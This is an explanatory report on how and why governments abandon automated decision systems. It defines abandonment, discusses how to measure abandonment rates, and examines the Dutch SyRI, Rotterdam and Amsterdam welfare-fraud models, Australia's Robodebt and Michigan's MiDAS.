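# How often governments abandon the algorithms they deploy, and why

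## What it means for a government to abandon an algorithm

Public offices make very large numbers of decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, whose claim deserves a second look, which child goes to which school, and who may enter the country. Software now makes some of these decisions and helps officials with others. An *automated decision system* is software that does either, so the term includes software that informs a decision a person still signs off on, as is often the case. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study of cancelled government systems, uses the term in much the same way, for technical systems meant to help or replace human decision making.

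According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the federal rules cover programs that decide a case alone and programs that give an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation. They exclude software that only applies a plain legal condition, such as a minimum age of 18, because checking an age takes no judgement. How advanced the software is makes no difference, so even a short list of rules that officials wrote from experience is covered.

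Allocating school places is a simple example of such written rules. The British government keeps a *register*, a public list of the algorithms it uses. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), its guidance for contributors to the register, describes an invented council whose popular schools have more applicants than places. The council has published criteria for who comes first, including distance from the school and special needs. Its software applies these criteria to every application and assigns each child to a school, as a clerk could do by hand.

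Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, used machine learning to check claims for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. In machine learning, a program derives a rule from data, usually past cases, instead of following one that an official wrote. The agency introduced the system in 2013, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The system gave each claimant a *risk score*, a number that ranks people by the predicted chance of some outcome, and a high enough score triggered a fraud investigation.

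### From proposal to retirement

Someone proposes a system, a team or contractor designs and builds it, and the office tries it on a limited scale. If the trial satisfies the people in charge, the system becomes part of daily work until the office stops using it. Official schemes divide this life cycle into different numbers of stages. The Australian Government's *AI system lifecycle* has three: discover, operate and retire. A template for British public bodies, *Algorithmic Transparency Standard in a standard format iteration 2* (2022), has six: idea, design, development, beta or pilot, production, and retired. Both end in retirement, which need not mean that the system failed, since software wears out like other things an office buys.

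A *pilot* is a limited trial, on real or historical cases, before full use. A system is *deployed* once officials use it in real work beyond such a trial. But a pilot can also affect people. The Canadian rules treat a small-scale trial as real use if its outputs contribute to decisions about actual clients, and exempt a trial on sample data if nobody acts on the results. An office that drops a system after a year of live decisions may owe somebody an explanation, but if it drops one after a trial on old files, the trial has arguably served its purpose. Redden and colleagues also point out that a cancellation is not always a bad outcome.

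Official labels can fail to distinguish between algorithms abandoned after deployment and those dropped before it. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, requires most federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gives four possible stages: pre-deployment, pilot, deployed and retired. A use is *retired* if the agency reported it the year before and has since stopped developing or using it. The label therefore covers both a service that ran for a decade and a project that ended during purchasing.

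### Stops, pauses, swaps and bans

*Abandonment* is a public body's decision to stop building or using a system, for any reason. Three other events look similar in the news.

A *suspension* is a stop that the public body declares to be temporary. Until August 2020 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, sorted visa applicants with a "streaming tool" that gave each of them a red, amber or green rating. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, began a legal challenge on the ground that the tool discriminated. The government's lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool "pending a redesign", and Computer Weekly (2020) reported a stop from 7 August and a redesign by 30 October. This made it a suspension in August 2020, although the headline of UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020)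 suggests a permanent end. Whether it became an abandonment depended on what officials did after October.

Computer Weekly used both "suspended" and "discontinued" for the Swedish case. The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025 and closed it with *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025). That decision records that the agency using the risk model had taken it out of use and had no current plans to bring it back. The case counts as an abandonment because nobody declared the stop temporary. "No current plans" does not rule out a return, however, and the entry will have to change if the agency brings the model back.

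*Replacement* is the end of one system because another takes over the same task. It counts as abandonment under a definition that accepts any reason for ending a system. But the task stays automated, so anyone who wants to know whether governments are retreating from automation should exclude replacements. In an update, the same system continues, though the line between a large update and a replacement is not sharp. One workable rule, from the Government of Canada, is that a change in what the system does or whom it affects makes it a new system for the purposes of the directive, while maintenance, security patches and minor retraining do not.

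If a city council forbids its police to use facial recognition, and the police have never used it, no system has stopped. Redden and colleagues nevertheless include such bans, which make up 18 of the 61 entries on their list of paused and cancelled systems. Some of those police forces may have tried facial recognition through an outside supplier beforehand, in which case the ban did end actual use. Without evidence of earlier use, though, a ban should be counted separately.

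### Two published definitions

Researchers do not agree on what abandonment covers. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a decision by people with authority over a system to stop developing, deploying or using it because of its harms or potential harms. This includes decisions not to build a system at all, if harm is the reason. The paper distinguishes abandonment from repair, where the owner fixes the system and keeps it.

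In *To Build or Not to Build*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) distinguish *non-development*, a decision not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, a decision to stop building or using one for whatever reason. Their survey asked people who work on AI for cases in which an organisation had not built a system, or had stopped building it, "for any reason", which covers decisions made because of money, missing data or a change of priorities. They object that Johnson and colleagues treat abandonment as a reaction to harm and so overlook systems that ended for more ordinary reasons.

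Whether a system counts as abandoned depends on the definition. Suppose a county buys a program that ranks repair requests from public housing tenants by urgency. After three years the supplier doubles its fee, and the county cancels the contract. Chappidi and Singh would count this as an abandonment, but Johnson and colleagues would not.

Suppose that in the second year a tenants' group also showed that the program ranked requests written in poor English near the bottom, and that the county mentioned only the fee when it cancelled. The case would still count as one abandonment under the broad definition. Under the narrow definition, somebody would have to decide whether the complaint influenced the county's decision, perhaps with only the county's own explanation as evidence.

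Or suppose the county never bought the program because its lawyers warned about discrimination. Johnson and colleagues would count that as an abandonment, while Chappidi and Singh would call it non-development. So the "broad" and narrow definitions each include events that the other leaves out.

The narrow definition makes sense for studying abandonment as a remedy for harm, which was its original purpose. It has a serious drawback for counting how often governments stop using systems, because it depends on motive, which is often unknown. Johnson and colleagues found that relatively few owners gave public reasons for dropping a system, and they suspect that unpublished considerations, such as financial projections, played a part in some of the cases they studied. A definition that accepts any reason requires only evidence that the system ended. The reason can then be recorded separately,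 or marked "unknown".

The choice of unit matters nearly as much. Johnson and colleagues treat a product that many police departments use as one system, and call it abandoned if at least one department has dropped it. If three of 30 departments cancelled a product, they would count one abandoned system, whereas counting each department's use separately would give three abandonments out of 30. The separate count fits better when the subject is the decisions of public bodies, because each department made its own decision.

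### Quiet endings

An abandonment is a *quiet abandonment* unless the public body itself publicly announced it and gave a reason at about the time it happened. Anyone can check this. The stated reason need not be the real one, which an outsider usually cannot establish.

The visa tool would pass this test. UKAuthority's *Home Office shelves visa streaming algorithm* quotes a Home Office statement that the department had been reviewing the tool and would redesign its processes to make them more streamlined and secure. The campaigners, who had called the tool racist, may have found this explanation thin, but it was public and prompt, and it gave a reason.

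The Swedish model is harder to classify. Försäkringskassan told the regulator IMY in a letter on 5 September 2025 that it had stopped using the model a little over a month before. IMY published its decision on 18 November. When Computer Weekly then asked for the reason, a spokesperson said the agency had stopped in order to assess whether the model complied with the European Union's new AI regulation, and added that it now received data from employers on absences, among other data. The letter was not a public statement, and the answer to Computer Weekly came too late, more than three months after the agency stopped. Unless the agency put out its own notice around the beginning of August, this was a quiet abandonment, even though journalists had exposed the model in November 2024 and Amnesty International had called for its end.

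An entry in a register can count as a statement if it appears promptly and includes the reason, but the rules do little to encourage that. OMB's inventory is annual and has no field for why a use ended. British guidance says teams "can" tell the managers of the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* that a tool is no longer in use, but doesn't require them to. An entry marked only "retired" fails the test because it gives no reason. It does prove that the system ended, and the public doesn't learn even that about many other systems.

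### From a list to a rate

To know how common cancellation is, we need a *base rate*, which here means the share of all comparable systems that governments abandon. A list of cancelled systems, however long, can't give us that share because it leaves out the total number of systems. Twenty cancellations would be a disaster among 40 systems but hardly worth mentioning among 2,000, and the list would look the same in both cases.

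The way researchers compile such lists makes them worse as samples. Redden and colleagues asked experts for examples and searched by keyword, and they warn that without government registers it is difficult to identify patterns with certainty. Johnson and colleagues picked their cases partly for the amount of public documentation, and they state that the set is not comprehensive. Percentages drawn from such collections are not base rates for government. In Johnson and colleagues' hand-picked set of disputes, which includes campaigns against systems that survived, 60 percent of the systems had ended. In the incident database that Chappidi and Singh searched, a crowdsourced record of harms and controversies, fewer than 5 percent of entries involved abandonment. Both collections include companies as well as public bodies.

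The numerator, the count of abandoned projects, is probably too low as well. Chappidi and Singh point out that abandoned projects get fewer resources and less documentation, so those that end early are the hardest to find. Registers only partly solve this problem. The British register publishes records only for tools in pilot or production, so it omits projects that end before the pilot stage. The American inventory includes early projects, but not those of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

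Even in a good register, the *annual abandonment rate* differs from the share of systems ever stopped. The annual rate is the share of systems listed at the start of a year that public bodies stop during that year, while the share ever stopped accumulates over time. If a register starts with 100 systems, none are added, and a tenth of those remaining end each year, then ten stop in the first year, nine in the second, and about 59 remain after five years. The annual rate is still 10 percent, but the share ever stopped has reached 41 percent. If the annual rate is a constant *r*, the share ever stopped after *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Someone who mistook 41 percent for the annual rate would conclude that only about seven systems were left after five years, instead of 59.

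Real registers grow, so dividing the number of systems retired in a year by the number of entries at the end of it understates the rate of abandonment. If a register starts the year with 100 systems, ten of them stop, and public bodies add 200 new ones, the next list has 300 entries: 90 still in use, 200 new and ten labelled "retired". Ten out of 300 is about 3 percent, but the 200 new systems were not on the list when the year began. The rate should be based on the original 100 systems, which makes it 10 percent.

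The American rules are another reason the old inventories are needed. OMB requires agencies to list a retired use in only one inventory, so the latest inventory alone cannot show what share of uses have ever been retired. Agencies may also remove entries that no longer meet the criteria for inclusion, so a missing entry does not prove that a system ended. Because the "retired" label applies only to uses that appeared in the previous year's inventory, a project that starts in February and ends in October can fall between two December inventories and never be counted.

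## Dutch welfare-fraud scoring: SyRI, Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Dutch authorities have built several systems to choose which people on benefits to investigate for fraud, and three of them ended in different ways. A court struck down the law behind SyRI, the national system. Rotterdam paused its model and later gave up on building a better one, and Amsterdam dropped its model after a pilot. None of the three could stop a payment by itself, because officials investigated the people it flagged and then decided about their payments.

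### How SyRI produced a risk report

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") linked files that different public bodies held on the same people, to find combinations that might point to fraud with benefits, allowances or taxes (The Hague District Court, 2020). The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, fines, property, housing, debts, pensions and benefits.

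To use SyRI, at least two public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, had to apply together to the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment, naming the data they would supply and the risk model they wanted. The Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities, merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. Software then checked the coded records against the risk model, a list of indicators that carried more points the less likely they were to occur. If a record's total reached a fixed cut-off, the bureau decoded it and sent it to the ministry's inspectorate. Analysts there removed false alarms, and the minister issued a "risk report" on each remaining person, which was grounds for an investigation but not evidence of fraud.

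The ministry kept the indicators secret so that fraudsters could not adapt to them, but it gave some examples in court, including low water use. As AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020) explains, someone who claims the higher benefit for single people but uses little water may be living with a partner elsewhere. A broken meter could also explain the low reading. Residents could ask to see the register of risk reports, but nobody had to tell them individually that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report on them existed.

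### Where SyRI ran and what it found

Joint inspection teams from several public bodies were using the technique before the law was passed. Between 2008 and 2014, they used SyRI or its forerunners in 22 of their 160 projects, nearly always to check addresses in a particular neighbourhood. The ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2015), put the proceeds of the 21 finished projects at about €22 million, more than half of it in tax assessments and fines. One project in Utrecht brought in about €3 million, and one in Almelo brought in nothing. The letter doesn't estimate what the teams would have found if they had picked addresses some other way, so the total doesn't show how much linking the files added.

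After SyRI got its own legal basis in 2014, public bodies launched five projects under the new law, two in Rotterdam and one each in Eindhoven, Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem. According to AlgorithmWatch, they carried out only two and cancelled the other three, and the newspaper de Volkskrant found in 2019 that none had detected new fraud. One of the Rotterdam projects covered the districts of Bloemhof and Hillesluis. The mayor ended it before any court had ruled, because of doubts about its legality, according to a letter to the city council from the trade union federation FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021).

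Buitenweg, an opposition member of parliament, needed three rounds of written questions to find out what had happened in Capelle. In the first, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2018), State Secretary Van Ark answered that SyRI had produced 137 risk reports there, which led to 41 addresses, and that the data had since been destroyed, so nobody could reconstruct the whole procedure. The ministry had in fact had an evaluation of the project since March 2018, and it published a version in June 2019. In the second exchange, under the same title (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2019), Van Ark blamed the delay on staff changes and said the reports had played no part in the inspections because some data fields had been filled in wrongly. The third exchange (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2020) revealed that the ministry had published a draft by mistake. The draft stated that no investigation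 had followed from SyRI, but the final version left this out. Van Ark could not find out why, but confirmed that, as far as could be traced, there had been no investigations.

### The judgment of February 2020

Several civil society groups sued the state in 2018, and FNV joined them. The court ruled on 5 February 2020 under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Article 8(2) lets a state interfere with private life if the interference has a basis in law, serves a listed aim such as the country's economic wellbeing, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The last condition requires, among other things, a fair balance between the aim and the intrusion.

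The court agreed with much of the state's argument. It accepted that fraud undermines support for social security, that the government should use new technology to fight it, and that there was a pressing social need for the law. It also held that the state did not have to prove beforehand that SyRI worked, so the claimants' point that the projects had found nothing did not help their case.

The court found that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy, mainly because nobody outside the government could check SyRI. The state described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but kept the risk model and indicators secret to prevent fraudsters from gaming them. The court therefore could not tell whether the description was right, and a person with a risk report against them could hardly contest it. The court also saw a danger of discrimination,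 since the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts and the model might have linked risk to low income or a migration background. It did not find that this had happened, but it found that the law gave no means of checking whether officials had prevented it.

The other reason was the amount of data SyRI could use. The judges found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that was not eligible. Each participating body decided for itself whether its files were necessary, and no independent party reviewed the combined files in advance. A steering group advised the minister, but its members were bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and the minister could ignore its advice.

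The court declared the provisions on SyRI non-binding towards the claimant groups and the people whose interests they represent. It did not forbid risk profiles in general, and it left in force the section of the act that lets public bodies exchange data to fight fraud. It also refused to order the state to publish its models or destroy the data. The court found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, but did not decide whether the report was an automated decision of the kind that European data protection law restricts. It also did not test SyRI against the specific articles of that law, or rule on whether the Dutch legislation was clear enough to count as a proper legal basis.

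The government treated this as the end of SyRI in its existing form. In her *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), dated 23 April, Van Ark told parliament that the state would not appeal, partly because, she conceded, SyRI had not proved efficient and effective against fraud. She also wrote that no SyRI projects were running and that no new requests had come in for some time.

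The public bodies entitled to use SyRI had already stopped asking for it before the judgment made its end definite and public, so I would not read this as a court stopping a working system. We can't know whether the state would have fought on for a tool that found a lot of fraud, though the letter suggests that it might have.

 Van Ark wanted a new instrument with better safeguards, and ordinary risk-based inspections and the joint teams continued.

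Other authorities reacted too. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that the national employment agency began to review its fraud systems, and that the tax service shut one down while the data protection authority was investigating it. Meanwhile, the cabinet pursued a separate bill to give partnerships of public bodies a legal basis for pooling data. In Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), the SyRI claimants reminded ministers that the court had objected to weak limits and a lack of safeguards against arbitrary use, and that the government had accepted the ruling. Parliament passed the bill in 2024.

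### The childcare benefits model

The tax authority had its own risk model for childcare benefits, which became notorious through the *toeslagenaffaire*, the scandal in which the authority wrongly pursued parents for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, describes it as a machine learning model, one of several ways the authority selected parents for investigation. The Dutch data protection authority criticised the model for using, among other things, whether a recipient was a Dutch national. The tax authority abandoned it after the scandal came to light in 2019.

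Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the damage came from the model. Officials decided how to treat the families that the model put on a list. The scandal changed how people saw similar systems, including the one Rotterdam had been running since 2017.

### Rotterdam's ranking of welfare recipients

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients and checks some of them every year. The consultancy Accenture helped build a model for choosing whom to check and, according to WIRED, praised it as an example to other cities. The city took over development in 2018.

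The model was trained on people the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The fraud label also covered honest mistakes. The model calculated a risk score between 0 and 1 from 315 facts about a person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments. It used 500 decision trees, each a sequence of up to nine questions, and each new tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones. The city ranked recipients by score and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Some only had to send in documents, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes.

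According to the city's own evaluation, the model was 50 percent better than random selection at finding violations. Random checks found some violation in about 21 percent of cases. If the 50 percent refers to the same measure, 1,000 investigations would have found about 315 violations instead of 210, and the other 685 people would have been investigated without any violation being found. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance data for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the city's figure is right, but the gain was small for such an intrusive system.

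*Gekleurde technologie*, published in April 2021 by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that the city had no complete list of its algorithms, no one with overall responsibility for them, and no practice of checking whether they did better than older methods. It also found that nobody could trace how the welfare model's makers had settled ethical questions, and that recipients could not see how the algorithm had contributed to their being called in. It warned that inputs such as low literacy could bias the results by acting as proxies for information the model was not supposed to use. The city executive accepted all six of the report's recommendations. FNV and Platform Burgerrechten asked the council to go further and stop profiling people until it was clear whether this could be done lawfully.

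Rotterdam put the model on hold in mid-2021. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had found bias it could not remove, even after changing the selection of variables four times. The audit had come a few months earlier and probably added to the pressure, but the city's explanation is plausible on its own.

### What the journalists found inside the model

Lighthouse Reports spent about two years obtaining the code, the trained model and, by accident, the training data, which the city had left in the source code of some charts. This let the journalists run the model themselves. They first tested for *statistical parity*, which holds if two groups have the same chance of a high-risk label:

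P(high risk | group A) = P(high risk | group B)

A gap on this test might come from other differences between the groups, such as age, so the journalists also ran a second test. They made two copies of the whole dataset, made everyone a man in one and a woman in the other, left all else unchanged, and compared the scores. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. People were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged when everyone's Dutch was set to poor as when it was set to good. When the journalists combined traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

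Age affected the score most, and younger people scored higher. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, the group the model rated as most suspicious, whereas a representative sample would have had about 880.

These tests show who got high scores, but not whether the scores were wrong. Without the fraud labels, Lighthouse Reports could not check whether young people or women had broken the rules more often, or whether the model made more mistakes about them. Even if it had found higher rates of rule-breaking in these groups, they might have reflected where investigators had looked in the past. The city accepted the overall findings and agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. Its programmers had written a script to test for over-represented groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

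Rotterdam was still working on a redesign when the investigation appeared in 2023, but later gave it up, making the pause permanent. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, states that Rotterdam could not rule out bias related to nationality or origin and had stopped developing an improved model. The current version of the entry dates from July 2024 and gives February 2022 as the end of use, some months later than the date Lighthouse Reports gives. It also states that the algorithm did not process age, which is hard to reconcile with the model the journalists ran.

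The entry doesn't indicate a direct replacement. Until 2021 the city had also selected people at random and through thematic studies, neither of which requires a risk score.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to help staff decide which new welfare applications needed investigation, before applicants received any money. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, it calculated a risk score from municipal data such as address, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims. *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a technology consultant's blog post, reports that it used 15 criteria, compared with Rotterdam's 315. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that largely adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised or lowered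 a score.

The city prepared thoroughly. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide. Some of the city's advisers still disliked the plan to score every welfare application. Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025) report in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally for almost two years, was shocked to hear of it.

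The first tests showed bias, and the city responded by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose the files cover 100 people from each of two groups, with 40 recorded violations in the first group and 20 in the second. A model trained on these files will tend to treat membership of the first group, or any trait correlated with it, as a warning sign. In a standard form of reweighting, each violation in the first group counts as 0.75 of a case and each in the second as 1.5, so both groups have a weighted total of 30. Once the files without violations are weighted in the same way, group and violation are no longer correlated in the data.

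But this only repairs the old files. New applicants may differ from the people in those files, and a model can flag two groups at equal rates while making more mistakes about one. Amsterdam therefore had good reason to try the revised model on real applications before relying on it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that the model was still biased in that live pilot, including against women. The city scrapped it, and the register gives September 2023 as the end date.

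Of the three cases, Smart Check is the clearest example of a pilot serving its purpose. The city set out to build a fair model, tested it, and stopped when the test showed it had not succeeded. Applicants in the pilot did bear some of the burden of the test, since their applications were real. After the city dropped the tool, staff went back to choosing which applications to investigate.

### What Dutch municipalities still use

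Dutch welfare checks still use software after these systems ended. The register's entries marked "in use", with updates as late as August 2025, include programs that look for recipients with undeclared income or with assets above the legal limit. Municipalities get the information for the income checks from the Inlichtingenbureau, the foundation that linked the files for SyRI. These programs mostly compare a recorded fact with a legal condition, which is easier to explain to the recipient, and easier to contest, than a score built from hundreds of traits. Another entry, last updated in May 2024, is closer to the older approach because it selects "potential high-risk addresses" where several unrelated people have registered.

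## Automated debts and fraud findings: Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan

Checks that compare records with a legal condition, like those Dutch municipalities still run, can go badly wrong if the records lack the fact needed to apply the law. This happened with Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan. SyRI only picked people for officials to investigate, but these two systems issued debts and fraud findings against people who had not disproved a mismatch in their records.

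### How income averaging produced a debt

Under Australian law, a social security benefit depends on what the recipient earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the law and policy. The tax office had earnings figures from employers, but often only annual totals.

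DHS had compared the two sets of figures for years. A large gap used to mean that an officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details, according to the public inquiry's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Officers did this for about 20,000 files a year. Robodebt, which Services Australia, the successor to DHS, calls the Income Compliance Program, was meant to work through 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years with as little staff time as possible. It worked like this:

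1. Software compared the income an employer had reported to the tax office with the income the recipient had reported to DHS.
2. If the two differed, DHS told the recipient to go online and explain.
3. If the recipient didn't answer, couldn't document their pay or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights it covered, often a whole year.
4. In any fortnight on benefit where this average was more than the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment.
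5. DHS demanded the money back, in many cases with a 10 percent penalty.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 in each of the 13 fortnights from July to December, $26,000 in total, and then loses the job. From January to June they claim a benefit and truthfully report no income. In this simplified example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, and each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight reduces it by 50 cents. With no income, this person is entitled to the full $500 and owes nothing.

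Averaging spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the financial year, so the person appears to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight on benefit. The calculated entitlement falls to 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50 a fortnight, an apparent overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 over the 13 fortnights. The penalty brings the demand to $6,435, even though the employer's total and all of the person's reports were correct.

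Averaging income is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out that it works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Whiteford noticed the error in 2017 and, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, thought "they can't possibly have done that".

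A recipient could avoid averaging by producing payslips, but DHS was asking about work up to five years earlier, and its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed. DHS also deliberately left its compliance division's phone number out of the letters to push people online, and it sent many letters to addresses that former recipients had left. Only about 40 percent of people made contact in pilots in 2015, so DHS had reason to expect averaging to decide most cases. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online version.

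### Five years of legal warnings

Lawyers inside the Department of Social Services (DSS) advised in November 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the Minister for Social Services, received a briefing that included DSS's view that the plan needed a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

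The harm became widely known in December 2016, soon after DHS expanded from a trial of about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Newspapers reported plainly wrong debts and, in one case, a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, asked DSS whether averaging was lawful. DSS supplied a new in-house opinion that allowed it "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. To explain away the 2014 advice, DSS falsely claimed that DHS had since changed the proposal. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman raised no objection to the scheme's legality, and ministers cited the report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

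Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside individual debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. DHS complied with each decision but did not apply the reasoning to other debts. This was easier to do because the tribunal didn't publish these first-level decisions. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent DSS draft advice that averaging was not permissible. DSS did not have the advice finalised or act on it.

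Two recipients took their debts to the Federal Court in 2019. DHS tried to end the first case by recalculating the debt as zero. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who advised in September that averaging could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. In November the government conceded the point when it settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court made a declaration to that effect as part of the settlement. On 19 November a minister announced that DHS would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income.

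By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). All Robodebt amounts are in Australian dollars.

### The refunds, the inquiry and the second settlement

A class action to recover the money began on the day of the minister's announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on the main claim, and the government then promised to refund what people had paid and cancel the unpaid debts. The Royal Commission puts the refunds at $746 million and the debts written off at $1.751 billion. The second figure probably includes debts people had already repaid, because the two figures add up to far more than the total the court says the government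 claimed.

The government settled the class action in November 2020, and in June 2021 a judge approved a payment of about $112 million on top of the refunds. SBS News reports that about 45 percent of recipients got less than $100 from the settlement.

The Royal Commission, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the warning about legislation had disappeared. The commission made 57 recommendations, including that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and that the government consider a body with the power to audit them (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

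Holmes also referred six people to the anti-corruption authorities. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of them: a DHS manager who misled DSS in 2015 and a senior DSS official who misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison. The Commission referred nobody to prosecutors because it had too little evidence admissible in a criminal court.

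The inquiry's documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. Two members of the class applied to appeal against the first settlement, and the government agreed to a second one. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved up to $548.5 million: $475 million in compensation, $60 million for administration and $13.5 million in legal costs. Most claimants can either take a fixed payment, of $1,750 or $1,000, or have their claim assessed individually. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a death that a Robodebt contributed to.

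About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments for mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

Estimates of Robodebt's cost differ because they count different things. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* reports that the scheme was meant to save $4.7 billion but saved $406 million. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the minister read out the Royal Commission's estimate that running and winding back the scheme had cost $971 million, a net loss of $565 million. The second settlement came later and would bring the loss to about $1.1 billion if the government pays the full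 amount. The New Daily reports a cost of more than $2.4 billion. This is roughly the sum of the two settlements and the $1.763 billion in unlawful debts, but cancelling a debt that nobody owed isn't a real loss to the government.

### How MiDAS made a fraud finding

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the agency had wanted software that could decide as many parts of the claims process as possible by itself. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reports that the system cost 47 million US dollars.

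MiDAS compared employers' records with what claimants had told the agency. According to *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an earlier decision in the same lawsuit, when the software found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with ten days to reply. Certain answers, or failure to return the form, produced an automatic finding of fraud. MiDAS then generated the notice of the finding and started collection. Staff could have carried out most of these stages, but the process didn't require them to look at a case.

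Fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch in the records nor an unanswered questionnaire is good evidence of it. The agency often sent the questionnaire only to the claimant's online account, which people had little reason to check once their benefits had ended. Employers also reported wages by the quarter, so pay from before a layoff could seem to belong to the weeks of unemployment that followed. This error was similar to the one caused by Robodebt's income averaging, but on a smaller scale.

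Michigan charged penalties of four times the overpayment, the highest in the country according to Government Technology, and could take them from wages and tax refunds. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still seized his tax refund the following June, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). In September 2015 the agency accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money.

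The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015. According to Boing Boing (2016), quoting The Guardian, the change came in the run-up to a critical report by the state's auditor general. The agency abandoned only this function and kept using MiDAS, with staff checking each accusation.

### What the state found when it checked

In December 2016 the agency announced that its first review had re-examined 22,427 cases and reversed 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The computer had decided these cases alone, the Associated Press (2017) later reported.

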